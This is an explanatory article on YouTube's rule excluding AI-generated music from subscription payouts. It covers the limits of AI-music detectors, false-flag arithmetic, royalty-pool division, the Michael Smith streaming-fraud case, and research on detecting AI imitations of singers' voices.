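YouTube's payout rule requires distinguishing partly AI-generated tracks from the rest, which most of these experiments didn't test. A detector that labels every track as either AI or human has no suitable label for a partly AI-generated one.

Rigaud and colleagues tested this problem with 150 songs for which they had separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They passed one part of each song through Encodec to imitate generated sound, left the other unchanged, and mixed the two. An ordinary detector made no mistakes on the fully human and fully processed versions. But when real vocals were mixed with processed accompaniment at their original levels, it classified 98.67% of the songs as fully AI. If YouTube relied only on such a detector, nearly every singer with a generated backing track could lose money that the rule allows them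 to keep.

With the parts reversed, the detector flagged 55.33% of songs that had processed vocals over real accompaniment. The researchers suggest that the difference arises because accompaniment with drums is usually stronger in the high frequencies where the detector looks for peaks, and because singers are silent for part of most songs.

Separating the vocals from the accompaniment before running the detector failed because the separation software spread the traces across both parts. As a result, the detector classified 94.7% of the real vocals as generated when the accompaniment was processed. The team did better by using the software only to estimate how loud each part was from moment to moment. If signs of AI are strong while the singer is silent, the accompaniment is probably generated. A small classifier combined these loudness estimates with the detector's scores for two-second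 sections of the song.

This second method gave much better results, but its hardest task was still telling real vocals over generated accompaniment from a fully generated song, which is the distinction YouTube's rule makes. The experiment used only one decoder and simple, unmastered mixes, so it doesn't show how the method would work on commercial releases. *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026) studies the related problem of measuring the proportion of generated parts in a mix.

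YouTube can't answer that question from an ordinary detector's score. Afchar and colleagues warn against reading the score as a percentage of AI content, since a score of 0.6 doesn't mean a generator made 60% of the track. YouTube could use a high score as a reason to look for human parts, but not as proof that there are none.

### How many flags would be correct

Even a detector with low error rates can wrongly flag many tracks if few of the tracks it checks are AI-generated. Suppose a detector catches 98% of fully AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags 0.5% of human-made ones. These figures are invented, and the example leaves out partly generated tracks to keep the arithmetic simple.

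In the first case, YouTube checks 1 million new deliveries, of which 43% are AI-generated. Deezer reported a similar share, 44% of new uploads, in April 2026. In the second case, YouTube checks 100 million older tracks, of which 1% are AI-generated.

| | New deliveries | Older tracks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tracks checked | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |
| AI tracks | 430,000 | 1,000,000 |
| AI tracks caught | 421,400 | 980,000 |
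| AI tracks missed | 8,600 | 20,000 |
| Human tracks | 570,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Human tracks wrongly flagged | 2,850 | 495,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99.3% | 66.4% |

The detector is equally accurate on new deliveries and older tracks, but about one flag in 150 is wrong in the first group and about one in three in the second. If p is the share of tracks that are AI-generated, c the share of AI tracks caught and w the share of human tracks wrongly flagged, the share of correct flags is cp ÷ (cp + w(1 − p)). When p is small, most tracks are human, so even a low w can produce many wrong flags relative to correct ones.

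To make 99.3% of flags correct among the older tracks, YouTube would need to reduce wrong flags from one human track in 200 to about one in 15,000. The published tests on unfamiliar human music show much higher error rates. If the 5.6% error rate for Deezer's method in *MUSEBENCH* applied to all 99 million older human tracks, the method would wrongly flag more than 5.5 million of them.

Diab hasn't said whether YouTube will check its back catalogue. If it does, a useful safeguard would be to skip any recording that YouTube first received before today's generators existed, because they can't have made it. The release date in the delivery data would be less reliable than the date of receipt, because an uploader can enter a false one. An old album delivered again in 2026 might also look new if YouTube considered only the latest delivery.

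For more recent tracks, YouTube could require other evidence before removing a payout, such as a watermark or an account that uploads hundreds of songs a day. Running the same detector again wouldn't help much, because it would probably repeat its mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that services the size of YouTube use a small, fast detector as a first filter. Slower methods could then be reserved for the tracks it flags.

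Dugelay and colleagues go further and want a person involved in the decision. They warn that a false positive can irreparably harm a musician's income and reputation, and say a detector's score shouldn't be the only basis for automatic enforcement. But the older tracks in the example produce 1,475,000 flags, which would take nearly 250,000 hours to check at ten minutes each. YouTube could begin with the tracks that earn most, but musicians with small audiences would then wait longest for a correction.

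### Spotting and correcting a wrong flag

A musician whose recording is wrongly flagged as AI might first see the effect in a royalty statement. Suppose the recording earns $30 a month from subscriptions and $10 from advertising. If YouTube excluded it, the subscription income would fall to zero while the advertising income stayed near $10. A song that was losing its audience would usually earn less from both, and the fall would be more gradual.

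The difference would be harder to spot if the distributor combined the two incomes, because the musician would see only a drop from $40 to $10. YouTube hasn't shown how it will mark an excluded track on a statement, or whether it will keep reporting the track's subscriber plays. If it keeps reporting them, subscriber plays with no subscription income would strongly suggest that the track was excluded.

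YouTube's documented correction process covers AI labels on videos, which creators can usually change in YouTube Studio. Labels for content made with YouTube's own AI tools are an exception. If a video's pictures came from YouTube's video generator, Veo, the label could be permanent even if the music was entirely human.

A musician who loses a payout because of a wrong AI label could ask their distributor to check the AI declaration and correct it. That might restore the payout if the distributor entered the wrong value, but it might not help if YouTube's detector caused the problem, because YouTube doesn't rely on declarations alone. YouTube has published no procedure for appealing a payout decision.

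Afchar and colleagues describe a similar problem for students whose essays an AI checker has wrongly flagged. The students struggle to prove their honesty because the company keeps its method secret. A large neural network might provide only a score, whereas a detector based on frequency peaks could show which peaks led to the flag. A producer could then look for the program that left them.

YouTube hasn't said whether a musician who wins an appeal would get back the money lost during the months when the track was wrongly excluded. By then, YouTube might already have paid that money from the subscription pool to other rights holders.

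## Dividing subscription money once AI tracks are excluded

If YouTube stops paying a track from the subscription pool, the money that track would have earned has to go somewhere else. Where it goes depends on how YouTube divides the pool. Music services commonly use pro rata division, which splits a pool in proportion to each recording's share of all counted listening:

payout = pool × own streams ÷ all counted streams

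Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* describes how Spotify, Apple Music and Tidal each pay for all streams, or counted plays, from one royalty pool. Subscribers on the same plan pay the same fee, but someone who plays a thousand songs a month directs a hundred times as much of the pool as someone who plays ten.

### A worked example

A hypothetical service has $1,000,000 in its pool for one month and 500 million counted streams. Fully AI-generated tracks account for 2% of the streams, or 10 million. Each stream earns 0.2 cents, so the AI tracks earn $20,000 and an artist with 1 million streams earns $2,000.

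The service now stops paying for the AI tracks. It could remove their streams from the count and divide the same $1,000,000 by 490 million, which would raise the artist's payout to about $2,041. Or it could leave the count unchanged and keep the $20,000, and the artist would gain nothing.

| | AI tracks earn money | AI streams leave the count | Service keeps the AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counted streams | 500 million | 490 million | 500 million |
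| Value of one stream | 0.200 cents | 0.204 cents | 0.200 cents |
| Fully AI-generated tracks | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All other tracks | $980,000 | $1,000,000 | $980,000 |
| Artist with 1 million streams | $2,000 | $2,041 | $2,000 |
| Service | $0 | $0 | $20,000 |

Diab writes that the exclusion "keeps more of what fans pay going to human artists", which suggests that YouTube removes AI streams from the count. If YouTube kept the AI share instead, everyone else would still receive $980,000 in the example, so human artists would get no more of the fans' money than before. But YouTube has not published the calculation, and it could also return only part of the AI share to the pool, such as half.

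If a is the AI tracks' share of streams, removing those tracks from the count raises the payout for each remaining track by a ÷ (1 − a). The rise is about 2% when a is 2%, 11% when a is 10%, and 25% when a is 20%.

Because everyone's payout rises by the same percentage, the largest rights holders gain the most money. A label with 150 million streams in the example would get $6,122 more. If the artist with 1 million streams were signed to a label and received 25% of the income, only about $10 of the extra $41 would reach them. The major labels therefore had a stronger financial reason to lobby for the rule than most individual musicians. Constantin reports that Michael Nash, Universal Music's chief digital officer, called it "a very meaningful step".

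### How YouTube's contracts could change the result

Streaming services usually keep their contracts with labels, distributors and publishers confidential. Diab's post doesn't include the terms of YouTube's contracts, the percentage of fees that goes into the pool, or how YouTube measures listening. A three-hour generated sleep track would count once if YouTube counts plays, but as much as sixty three-minute songs if it counts minutes. Subscription prices also differ between countries, so a service may calculate a separate pool for each one. AI tracks could then take a large share of one country's pool and almost none of another's.

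Guaranteed payments could change who benefits from the exclusion. Large labels have sometimes negotiated a minimum income from streaming services. Suppose the label with 150 million streams had a guarantee of $310,000 a month. Before the exclusion, its streams would earn $300,000 and the service would add $10,000 to meet the guarantee. Afterwards, its streams would earn $306,122 and the service would add $3,878. The label would still receive $310,000, while the service would save $6,122. It isn't clear from the announcement whether any of YouTube's current contracts contain such a guarantee.

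YouTube Premium also complicates the division because its subscribers pay for ad-free videos of all kinds. The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) notes that creators in the YouTube Partner Program can earn a share of both subscription and advertising revenue. Someone who uploads a generated song as an ordinary video might therefore receive subscription money as a video creator rather than as a music rights holder. Diab's phrase "subscription payouts" could cover both kinds of payment, but he doesn't mention the Partner Program. If the exclusion applied only to the music pool, uploaders could have a reason to avoid distributors and post their songs as videos.

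### The cost of excluding a human artist by mistake

If the service in the example wrongly excluded the artist with 1 million streams, the artist would lose $2,041 a month. The rule adds only $41 a month to the artist's payout, so one month of wrongful exclusion would cancel about fifty months of gains.

The excluded artist's money would be spread across other people's statements. Because the artist's streams would also be removed from the count, another artist with 1 million streams would receive about $4 more. An increase that small would give others little reason to notice, so only the excluded artist could see that something was wrong.

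The total cost of such mistakes depends on how much people listen to the wrongly excluded tracks. If those tracks had 0.5% of human listening, their owners would lose about $5,000 a month to other rights holders, a quarter of the $20,000 that the rule takes back from AI tracks. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) says the company's detector wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. At that rate, and with average listening to the flagged tracks, the owners would lose at most about $100 a month. Almost all the money the rule moves would then come from AI uploaders. YouTube has published no error rate, so the same calculation can't be done for its detector.

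### Uploads compared with listening

Measuring dilution, the fall in everyone else's payout, requires knowing the AI tracks' share of counted streams. The most striking statistics about AI music are about uploads. They show how many files a service must store and check, but a track that nobody plays takes nothing from a pro rata pool.

Tidal, a streaming service owned by the American payments company Block, announced figures on AI music on 24 November 2026. It had detected 43% of the tracks delivered over the previous 90 days as wholly AI-generated, and over 60% of those delivered on 6 November (Giella, 2026, *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*). About 27 million tracks in its catalogue carried an AI tag, and all but about 1.1 million of them (96%) had no streams in the last three months (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*).

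Tidal had stopped paying royalties on these tracks in June, before the three months began. Anyone who had been using bots to play them for money had no reason to continue on Tidal. Such tracks might get more plays on a service that still paid for them. Tidal's figures also don't show how many plays the remaining 4% received. Each could have had only a handful, or a few could have been large hits.

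The 43% figure depends on the accuracy of Tidal's detector. Boles cites a report that Tidal uses Ircam Amplify, whose chief executive says its false positive rate is below 0.02%. But in the independent test by Liu and colleagues, Ircam Amplify detected only 71.1% of AI tracks. If it missed the same proportion at Tidal and flagged almost no human music, the true AI share of deliveries would be about 60%. Tidal's tracks may differ from those in the test, so this is only a rough indication that 43% could be too low.

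Deezer publishes AI tracks' share of listening as well as their share of uploads. On 13 October 2026, Wendel (2026) wrote for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. They made up more than half of deliveries on peak days. The share was roughly 10% when Deezer began counting in January 2025, according to The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026).

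Yet these tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue. Deezer removes streams it judges fraudulent before it divides the royalties.

Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in every thousand. It tags whole albums to reduce errors, although a human recording on a mostly AI-generated album could presumably get tagged too. Deezer doesn't explain in its notes how it identifies fraudulent streams, so outsiders can't check its 85% figure for them.

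Part of the gap between uploads and listening would exist even if Deezer did nothing. A new track competes with decades of older music, so tracks that make up a large share of one day's deliveries can still get a small share of the month's streams. But Deezer also keeps detected AI tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists, and it gives this as the reason for the low listening share. In a September 2025 statement, it similarly said the policy kept the effect on its royalty pool "minimal" (Deezer, 2025).

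The share could be higher on a service that recommended AI music freely. Resnikoff (2026), in *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music*, cites largely similar consumption figures from Deezer, Apple Music, Tencent Music and Spotify, which suggests that low listening isn't unique to Deezer. YouTube isn't among those services, and it may not match them because it mixes videos and music.

AI music can reach many people without taking up much of their listening. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that, of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. Those playlists came from other services, so the figure gives some idea of how far AI tracks have spread elsewhere. But one AI track in a playlist of several hundred is enough to put someone in that 57%, and people who switch services may not be typical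 listeners.

### How much money human artists lose

Deezer's percentages give a rough range for the increase in payouts from the hypothetical pool. If AI tracks had 1% of counted streams, removing them would raise the payout of an artist with 1 million streams from $2,000 to about $2,020. At 3%, the payout would rise to about $2,062.

The gain would be much smaller on a service that had already discarded fraudulent streams. If Deezer removed 85% of the AI streams as fraudulent, the rest would make up roughly 0.15% to 0.45% of listening, and excluding them too would add only $3 to $9 to the artist's $2,000. This estimate combines a 2025 fraud rate with a 2026 listening share, and the real gain could be somewhat larger because the fraud rate was given as "up to 85%".

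The benefit of YouTube's rule therefore depends partly on how well YouTube already finds fake plays. Excluding AI tracks could recover a few percent of the pool if YouTube misses most fake plays, but human artists may hardly notice the difference if it already catches most of them.

At YouTube's size, even a small percentage can be a large sum. For every $1 billion in a subscription pool, 1% to 3% would be $10 million to $30 million, and 0.15% to 0.45% would be $1.5 million to $4.5 million. On either estimate, Diab could be right both that AI music was drawing money away from human artists and that the effect was not yet significant. A musician whose plays vary by 10% from month to month would struggle to notice a 2% loss in a royalty statement.

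Deezer's low listening figure is more persuasive because the company sells its detection technology to other music companies, and so has a commercial reason to make the problem look large. It also took part in a study by CISAC, an international group of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. The study found that nearly 25% of creators' revenues could be at risk by 2028. AI tracks would need a quarter of the counted streams in a streaming pool for dilution alone to cost human artists a quarter of the money, which is more than eight times the top of Deezer's current range.

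Excluding AI tracks protects human artists as a group better than it protects any one of them. If subscribers replace 100,000 of the artist's 1 million plays with generated songs, the AI plays don't count, so the whole $1,000,000 still goes to other music. But the artist now has only 900,000 counted streams and receives about $1,837 instead of $2,041. The $204 difference goes to the other rights holders in the pool. Someone who records calm piano music for studying, which a generator can imitate easily, could lose income this way while the average human artist lost nothing.

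### Streaming fraud and the Michael Smith case

In streaming fraud, someone uploads music and uses automated accounts to play it for the royalties. Pro rata division makes this profitable because an account's fee doesn't limit how much its plays can earn. Suppose an account costs $11 a month and a bot uses it to play 600 tracks a day. At 0.2 cents a stream, its 18,000 monthly plays would earn $36, more than three times the fee. A service could prevent this profit by dividing each subscriber's fee only among the tracks that subscriber played, since an account's plays could then never earn more than its fee.

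Venable (2026) likewise traces the vulnerability to pooled royalties and payment by usage. AI removed a practical obstacle by supplying enough music to hide the fake plays. The Washington Times (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Michael Smith used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks because streaming services would have noticed unusually heavy playing of one song.

Smith, of Cornelius, North Carolina, ran his scheme from 2017 to 2024, according to court filings described in Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. He uploaded AI tracks in bulk and used automated programs to play them billions of times.

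Wieduwilt's *Musician pleads guilty to $8M AI streaming fraud* reports that 1,040 bot accounts produced 661,440 streams a day, or 636 each, and that Smith targeted Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. At times the scheme used as many as 10,000 accounts, according to Compton's *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026). The bots generated 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That is about 2.7 million a day, so Wieduwilt's lower figure probably comes from another stage of the scheme.

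If Smith had spread that month's streams evenly over 200,000 tracks, each would have had only about 400 plays. Many human musicians have similar numbers, so no single track would have looked suspicious. According to Wieduwilt, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, rather than the streaming services, flagged the fraud in early 2023. This organization collects American streaming royalties for songwriters and publishers.

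Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* says observers have called the case the first American criminal prosecution for AI-assisted streaming fraud. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (6 October 2026). Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had sought closer to four years.

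The Justice Department described both the streaming services and musicians as victims. Because the services divided their pools pro rata, Smith's bots cost musicians money without ever playing their songs. The bots increased the total number of streams, so each real stream earned slightly less.

### How far exclusion removes the incentive

If a service had recognised every fully AI-generated track, Smith would have earned nothing from its subscription pool, even if his bots had played his songs billions of times. The service would only have had to classify the tracks correctly, without proving that the plays were fake. Classifying tracks may be easier than proving fraud when the plays are spread thinly across thousands of tracks.

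A fraudster can still earn money from tracks that YouTube fails to recognise as fully AI-generated. Boles (2026), in *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*, also notes that fraudsters have an incentive to add a token human part so that a track counts as partly generated. Software could paste the same few recorded phrases into all 200,000 tracks.

Bots can also play music made by people, so YouTube would still need to look for fake plays even if it could identify AI music perfectly. Deezer's figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of its fraudulent streams are of tracks it does not classify as fully AI-generated. If AI tracks have 3% of Deezer's streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, then fraudulent streams of AI tracks make up about 2.6% of all streams, while fraud across the catalogue was 8%. This comparison again mixes figures from 2025 and 2026.

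A distributor can deliver the same track to many services, so a fraudster who loses YouTube's subscription money may still earn money from the others, depending on what they do. Someone who has already made the tracks and uploaded them elsewhere may spend almost nothing extra to add YouTube.

### What generated music can still earn from advertising

Generated tracks can still earn advertising revenue if they comply with the Partner Program's ban on mass-produced or repetitive content. The Desk reports that YouTube clarified in 2026 which videos can earn money. This originality test and the subscription rule can give opposite results. Someone who generates one unusual song and makes a video for it might earn advertising revenue but no subscription payout. A pianist who uploads 200 nearly identical recordings might fail the originality test but keep the subscription payout.

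It isn't clear whether the Partner Program's test also applies to generated tracks delivered by a distributor. YouTube might instead pay the advertising revenue from such tracks under its contract with the distributor. If that contract lacked a similar originality rule, a bulk producer could earn more by using a distributor than by opening a channel.

Advertising also means that an uploader with thousands of generated tracks still has some incentive to fake plays. A bot can use a free account without paying for a subscription, and each play may bring in money if YouTube mistakes the bot for a real viewer. The advertiser then pays for an advertisement that nobody saw.

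YouTube could remove AI tracks from the royalty pool without removing them from the site partly because free users who play them still see advertisements. Before the December announcement, Creative Bloq argued that YouTube didn't have its competitors' royalty-pool problem because it was mainly an advertising business, but that is too simple because YouTube also has many subscribers.

### Payments to songwriters

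Diab hasn't said whether YouTube will still pay the songwriters when it excludes a generated recording of a human-written song. If a second invented pool of $200,000 for songs is divided by the same 500 million streams, each stream earns a song's writers and publishers 0.04 cents. Without any exclusion, an AI cover with 1 million streams would earn them $400 and the uploader $2,000. If YouTube excluded only the recording, the uploader would lose the $2,000 but the songwriters would keep their $400. If it excluded the cover from both pools, the songwriters would also lose their $400 to other songwriters because of a recording they may never have approved.

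In a March 2026 interview, the singer SZA complained about AI covers of songs by another singer, Olivia Dean, saying that Dean "can't even collect the streams" (quoted in Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). Dean didn't perform on those recordings, so she would ordinarily have no claim to a performer's share. She could still have a claim as a songwriter for any song she helped write, but only if YouTube kept paying songwriting royalties on excluded recordings.

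Paying for every song, however, could reward people who wrote nothing. When a generator produces the tune and words as well as the recording, nobody wrote the song in the usual sense, but the uploader could register as its writer. In the example, if all 10 million AI streams were of such songs, these uploaders could collect $4,000 a month from the song pool. Fake plays would also still earn money. The body that reportedly flagged Smith collects song royalties, so the risk is not limited to payments for recordings.

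YouTube would therefore need to know who wrote the song as well as how the recording was made. A detector that finds a generator's traces in the sound can't show whether a person wrote the lyrics, and an uploader who wants the songwriter's money has a reason to claim to have written the song.

Even when artists are honest about using AI, it can be difficult to work out what to pay them. Telisha Jones, who releases songs as Xania Monet, writes the words and uses Suno for the music. If YouTube excluded her recordings but still paid for the songs, she would have a good claim as the lyricist. The tune might have no human author, so YouTube and the organisations that collect song royalties would have to decide whether to pay the composer's share to Jones as well or to nobody.

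## Recognising an AI imitation of a singer's voice

Finding tracks that imitate a singer's voice is a separate task from removing tracks from the subscription pool. Content ID isn't enough to find them because an imitation may not copy any registered recording.

In September 2026, for example, an almost 12-minute AI-generated Eminem song called "I'm Back" went viral on YouTube (Tangermann, 2026, *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral*). Eminem had never recorded the song, so he had no original to register.

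Some imitations are easier to find because they reuse existing music. *R&D spotlight* (Galka, 2024), written for Pex, a company that identifies audio for rights holders, describes several kinds. If an uploader replaces only the vocal on a known recording, the backing still matches the original. An AI cover has new audio but keeps the tune and words, which software can also compare with those of the original.

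### Synthetic voices and familiar voices

An imitation detector has to establish both that a voice is synthetic and that it resembles a particular artist's, because a genuine Eminem single also sounds like Eminem, and a generated song can have an anonymous voice that imitates nobody.

Pex's Voice ID measures resemblance, and Galka acknowledges that it can't distinguish real vocals from AI ones by itself. Pex therefore also identifies the song. When its software recognised "Careless Whisper", a George Michael recording, and separately recognised Michael Jackson's voice, Pex concluded that the vocal was AI-generated. This reasoning could be wrong if a singer really had covered someone else's song at a concert. It also doesn't help with a new song, which has no known singer to compare with the matched voice.

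YouTube's tool for faces has a similar weakness. YouTube warns enrolled creators that the tool may show them videos of their real faces, such as clips from their own videos on other channels. A popular singer's real voice may be in thousands of uploads, from official releases to phone recordings of concerts. Content ID could help YouTube exclude copies of registered recordings from a singer's matches, but a concert recording might not match anything in its database.

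### From a song to a similarity score

YouTube hasn't described how vocal likeness detection works. Published systems generally isolate the vocal, represent it as numbers, and compare those with numbers from genuine recordings of the artist. *From Real to Cloned Singer Identification* (Desblancs, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, built at Deezer.

Separation software first splits the song into vocals and backing. The system then takes six-second segments that contain singing and converts each into a spectrogram. A neural network turns the spectrogram into an embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers that describes the voice. Individual numbers need not match qualities a musician would name, such as breathiness or range.

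The network learns to produce embeddings from pairs of segments taken from different songs by the same singer. In each round of training, it receives 128 pairs and must give each segment an embedding closer to its partner's than to any other segment's. The training formula gives a segment with a similarity of 0.8 about 20 times the weight of one with 0.2, so a different singer who sounds similar affects the training much more than one who sounds nothing alike.

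The system also needs reference embeddings made from the artist's genuine recordings. Most established singers have plenty of recordings. YouTube says its existing likeness tool will use audio from a creator's own videos to search for their voice, and that it may later ask for a voice sample.

A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity:

similarity = sum of the products of matching numbers ÷ (length of list 1 × length of list 2)

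The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A similarity of 1 means that the lists have the same proportions, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. In this invented example, each embedding has only three numbers:

| | Embedding | Similarity to the artist |
|---|---|---:|
| Artist's reference | (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 |
| Upload A | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Upload B | (2, −1, 2) | 0.78 |
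| Upload C | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.44 |

For upload A, the products are 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. Both lists have a length of 3, so the similarity is 8 ÷ (3 × 3), or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.8, only A counts as a match. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 adds B, but the score can't show whether B is an imitation with heavy reverb or another singer with a similar voice.

Singers' voices can be told apart fairly clearly in real music. *Tutti* (2026), a paper about generating songs with several singers, compared 323,996 pairs of segments from the same verse with 100,000 pairs from different songs, and found that the segments within each pair were much more similar when they came from the same verse. But two segments of one verse usually share a microphone and effects as well as a singer, so an imitation would probably be harder to match with an album the singer made ten years earlier.

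### Moving the threshold

Suppose a tool checks 1,000 AI imitations of one artist and 100,000 vocals that have nothing to do with that artist. These results are also invented:

| Threshold | Imitations found | Imitations missed | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 950 | 50 | 2,000 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 850 | 150 | 300 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 400 | 20 | 97% |

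At a threshold of 0.6, the artist would find nearly every imitation but would have to review 2,950 matches, about two-thirds of them wrong. At 0.8, nearly every match would be right, but the artist would miss 400 imitations. A low threshold might suit a star with staff to review the matches, while a singer working alone might prefer a higher one that produces a shorter list.

Choosing a threshold gets harder as more artists join, because the tool has to compare each upload with all of them. At a threshold of 0.8, an unrelated vocal has a 0.02% chance of matching this artist. If 1,000 artists took part and each comparison had the same, independent chance of error, about 18% of unrelated vocals would match at least one artist. YouTube would then need a stricter threshold or good evidence that a voice was synthetic before showing it to anyone.

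Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the equal error rate. They adjust the threshold until the two error rates are equal, then report that rate. In the example, it would fall between 2% and 5%, at a threshold slightly below 0.6. A detector that guesses at random has an equal error rate of about 50%. The figure is useful for comparing detectors, but a service can choose a different threshold if false matches do more harm than missed imitations.

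### Detecting synthetic singing

In 2023, detectors that worked well on speech were almost useless on songs. For *SingFake*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 28.93 hours of real singing and 29.40 hours of AI imitations, covering 40 singers, from sites where users upload recordings. One speech detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fake speech and 58.12% on songs. Isolating the vocals reduced the error rate on songs only to 37.91%.

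Training on singing helped considerably. The best detector's equal error rate was 4.62% on new songs by a singer in its training data, and 8.23% on singers who weren't in that data. When the team compressed the songs by those other singers in four formats, the error rate rose to 13.62%. Isolating the vocals improved the other three detectors' results on singers outside the training data but made the best detector's slightly worse, perhaps because separation disturbs the traces of AI.

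All the detectors did poorly on Persian songs. The best one had an equal error rate of 42.77%, and no version of any detector did better than 38.54%. These songs differed from the training data in language, musical style and the sites they came from, so the test couldn't show which difference caused the errors. Zang and colleagues noticed that their separation software tended to mistake string instruments for voices, and Persian music uses many string instruments. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Singing Voice Graph Modeling for SingFake Detection*, later cut the best error rate for unfamiliar singers by about a quarter.

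The next collection of fakes, *CtrSVDD* (Zang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), was larger but less like the music on YouTube. It contains 260.34 hours of fake vocals generated with 14 methods, without any backing music. It became the basis for a competition described in *SVDD 2024* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2024), where the best of 47 teams achieved an equal error rate of 1.65% on these vocals. The competition also had a track for songs collected from the internet, but the organisers reported only results from their own basic detectors for that track. The 1.65% is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work on a full song with drums and guitars.

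By 2026, detectors trained on speech could also work on singing. *Alethia* (2026) trained its models to recognise only fake speech, then tested them on the CtrSVDD vocals. Two of them had equal error rates of 16.7% and 10.8%, and a third model beat a basic detector trained on the collection's own singing. These results are clearly better than those of the 2023 speech detectors, although clean vocals are an easier test than complete songs. But at the threshold that gives the 10.8% error rate, the detector would flag about one genuine vocal in nine as fake.

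Fakes from new generators remain difficult to detect. *Echoes* (2026) measured this for AI music in general by leaving one generator at a time out of the training data, which raised the average equal error rate from 15.06% to 22.33%. The increase was only two to three percentage points for Suno, but 10 to 11 for MusicGen. *AT-ADD* (2026), the plan for another competition, includes a similar test for singing. Contestants train detectors on voices altered by voice conversion, and the organisers test the detectors on fakes from five methods missing from the training data.

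People may not do much better by ear. *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports that listeners rated the output of five systems about as similar to the target singer as real recordings of that singer. The real recordings scored only around 70%, so the listeners found the task hard even without AI. An artist reviewing a match has an advantage, because they usually know whether they sang the song.

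### Identifying the singer being imitated

Desblancs and colleagues tested their system on 377 songs from YouTube with cloned voices of 67 singers. They trained one version on complete songs and another on isolated vocals. With 100 candidate singers, the version using isolated vocals identified the right singer for 65.8% of the clones, compared with 40.1% for the version using complete songs. With 800 candidates, the figures fell to 33.4% and 12.7%.

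The version trained on complete songs learned to recognise the backing as much as the voice. It rated a song's instrumental part as slightly more similar to the whole song than the vocal was. This did less harm with real recordings, because a singer's songs often have similar backing. With 700 candidate singers, it still identified the right one for 69.8% of real recordings, compared with 80.9% for the version using vocals. But people who clone a voice often put it over another artist's backing, which can make the software identify the wrong singer.

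These tests were easier than YouTube's task in one respect, because the right singer was always among the choices. Most vocals on YouTube don't belong to anyone who has joined the tool, so its software must also detect when a voice matches no one in the tool.

In *Not All Deepfakes Are Created Equal*, Salvi, Koops and Quinton (2025) of Universal Music trained a network on genuine commercial recordings from a collection of 2,000 singers. They isolated the vocals and sometimes added unrelated background music, which should make it harder for the network to rely on an artist's usual backing. They then tested it on complete songs, so the vocals would not need to be separated from every upload.

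The network's equal error rate was 4.31% on genuine recordings from Universal's collection and 15.56% on a public collection of genuine songs. It was 19.24% on a mixture of real and fake songs from social media, though this test had only 247 tracks by six artists. On the CtrSVDD vocals, it was 30.34% overall and ranged from 8.83% to 36.05% depending on the method used to make the fakes.

The researchers listened to the fakes with the highest error rates and found that many barely resembled the intended singer. If other listeners agree, some of the failures matter less, because an imitation nobody recognises is unlikely to mislead anyone. The team had not yet confirmed this explanation with a listening study.

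They also tried filtering out crude fakes, the ones easiest to recognise as AI, before identifying the singer. This reduced the equal error rate to 16.82% on CtrSVDD and 15.55% on the social media songs, but those figures cover only the tracks that passed the filter. An artist would get no help with a crude imitation that fans still found convincing, because the filter would discard it before the singer was identified. Genuine recordings also pass the filter, so YouTube would need another way to separate them from good imitations.

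Desblancs and colleagues warn that services shouldn't use results like theirs to justify removing songs, because singer identification is often wrong, especially with cloned voices. Deezer's figures date from 2024. YouTube may have a much better system, but it has published no error rates to show that.

### Hard cases

A tribute singer's voice can be close enough to the original to pass a similarity threshold. Diab describes the tool as finding AI-generated content, so it shouldn't report this singer. Only the part of the software that detects synthetic voices can prevent such a report. If that part mistakes pitch correction or vocal separation for AI, the tribute singer could appear on the star's list.

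**An artist's own processed voice.** Heavy vocal effects can cause a detector to miss an imitation or wrongly flag a genuine vocal. Desblancs and colleagues' system, choosing from 1,500 singers, had the right one among its five best guesses for about 86% of country and folk songs but only 41.6% of electronic ones. They suspect that effects such as reverb and the vocoder, which gives a voice a robotic sound, explain the gap. An uploader might therefore hide an imitation by processing it heavily. *Spectrogram-Based Detection of Auto-Tuned Vocals in Music Recordings* (Gohari, Bestagini and colleagues, 2024) presents a separate method for recognising automatic pitch correction, and a check of this kind might help explain some wrong flags.

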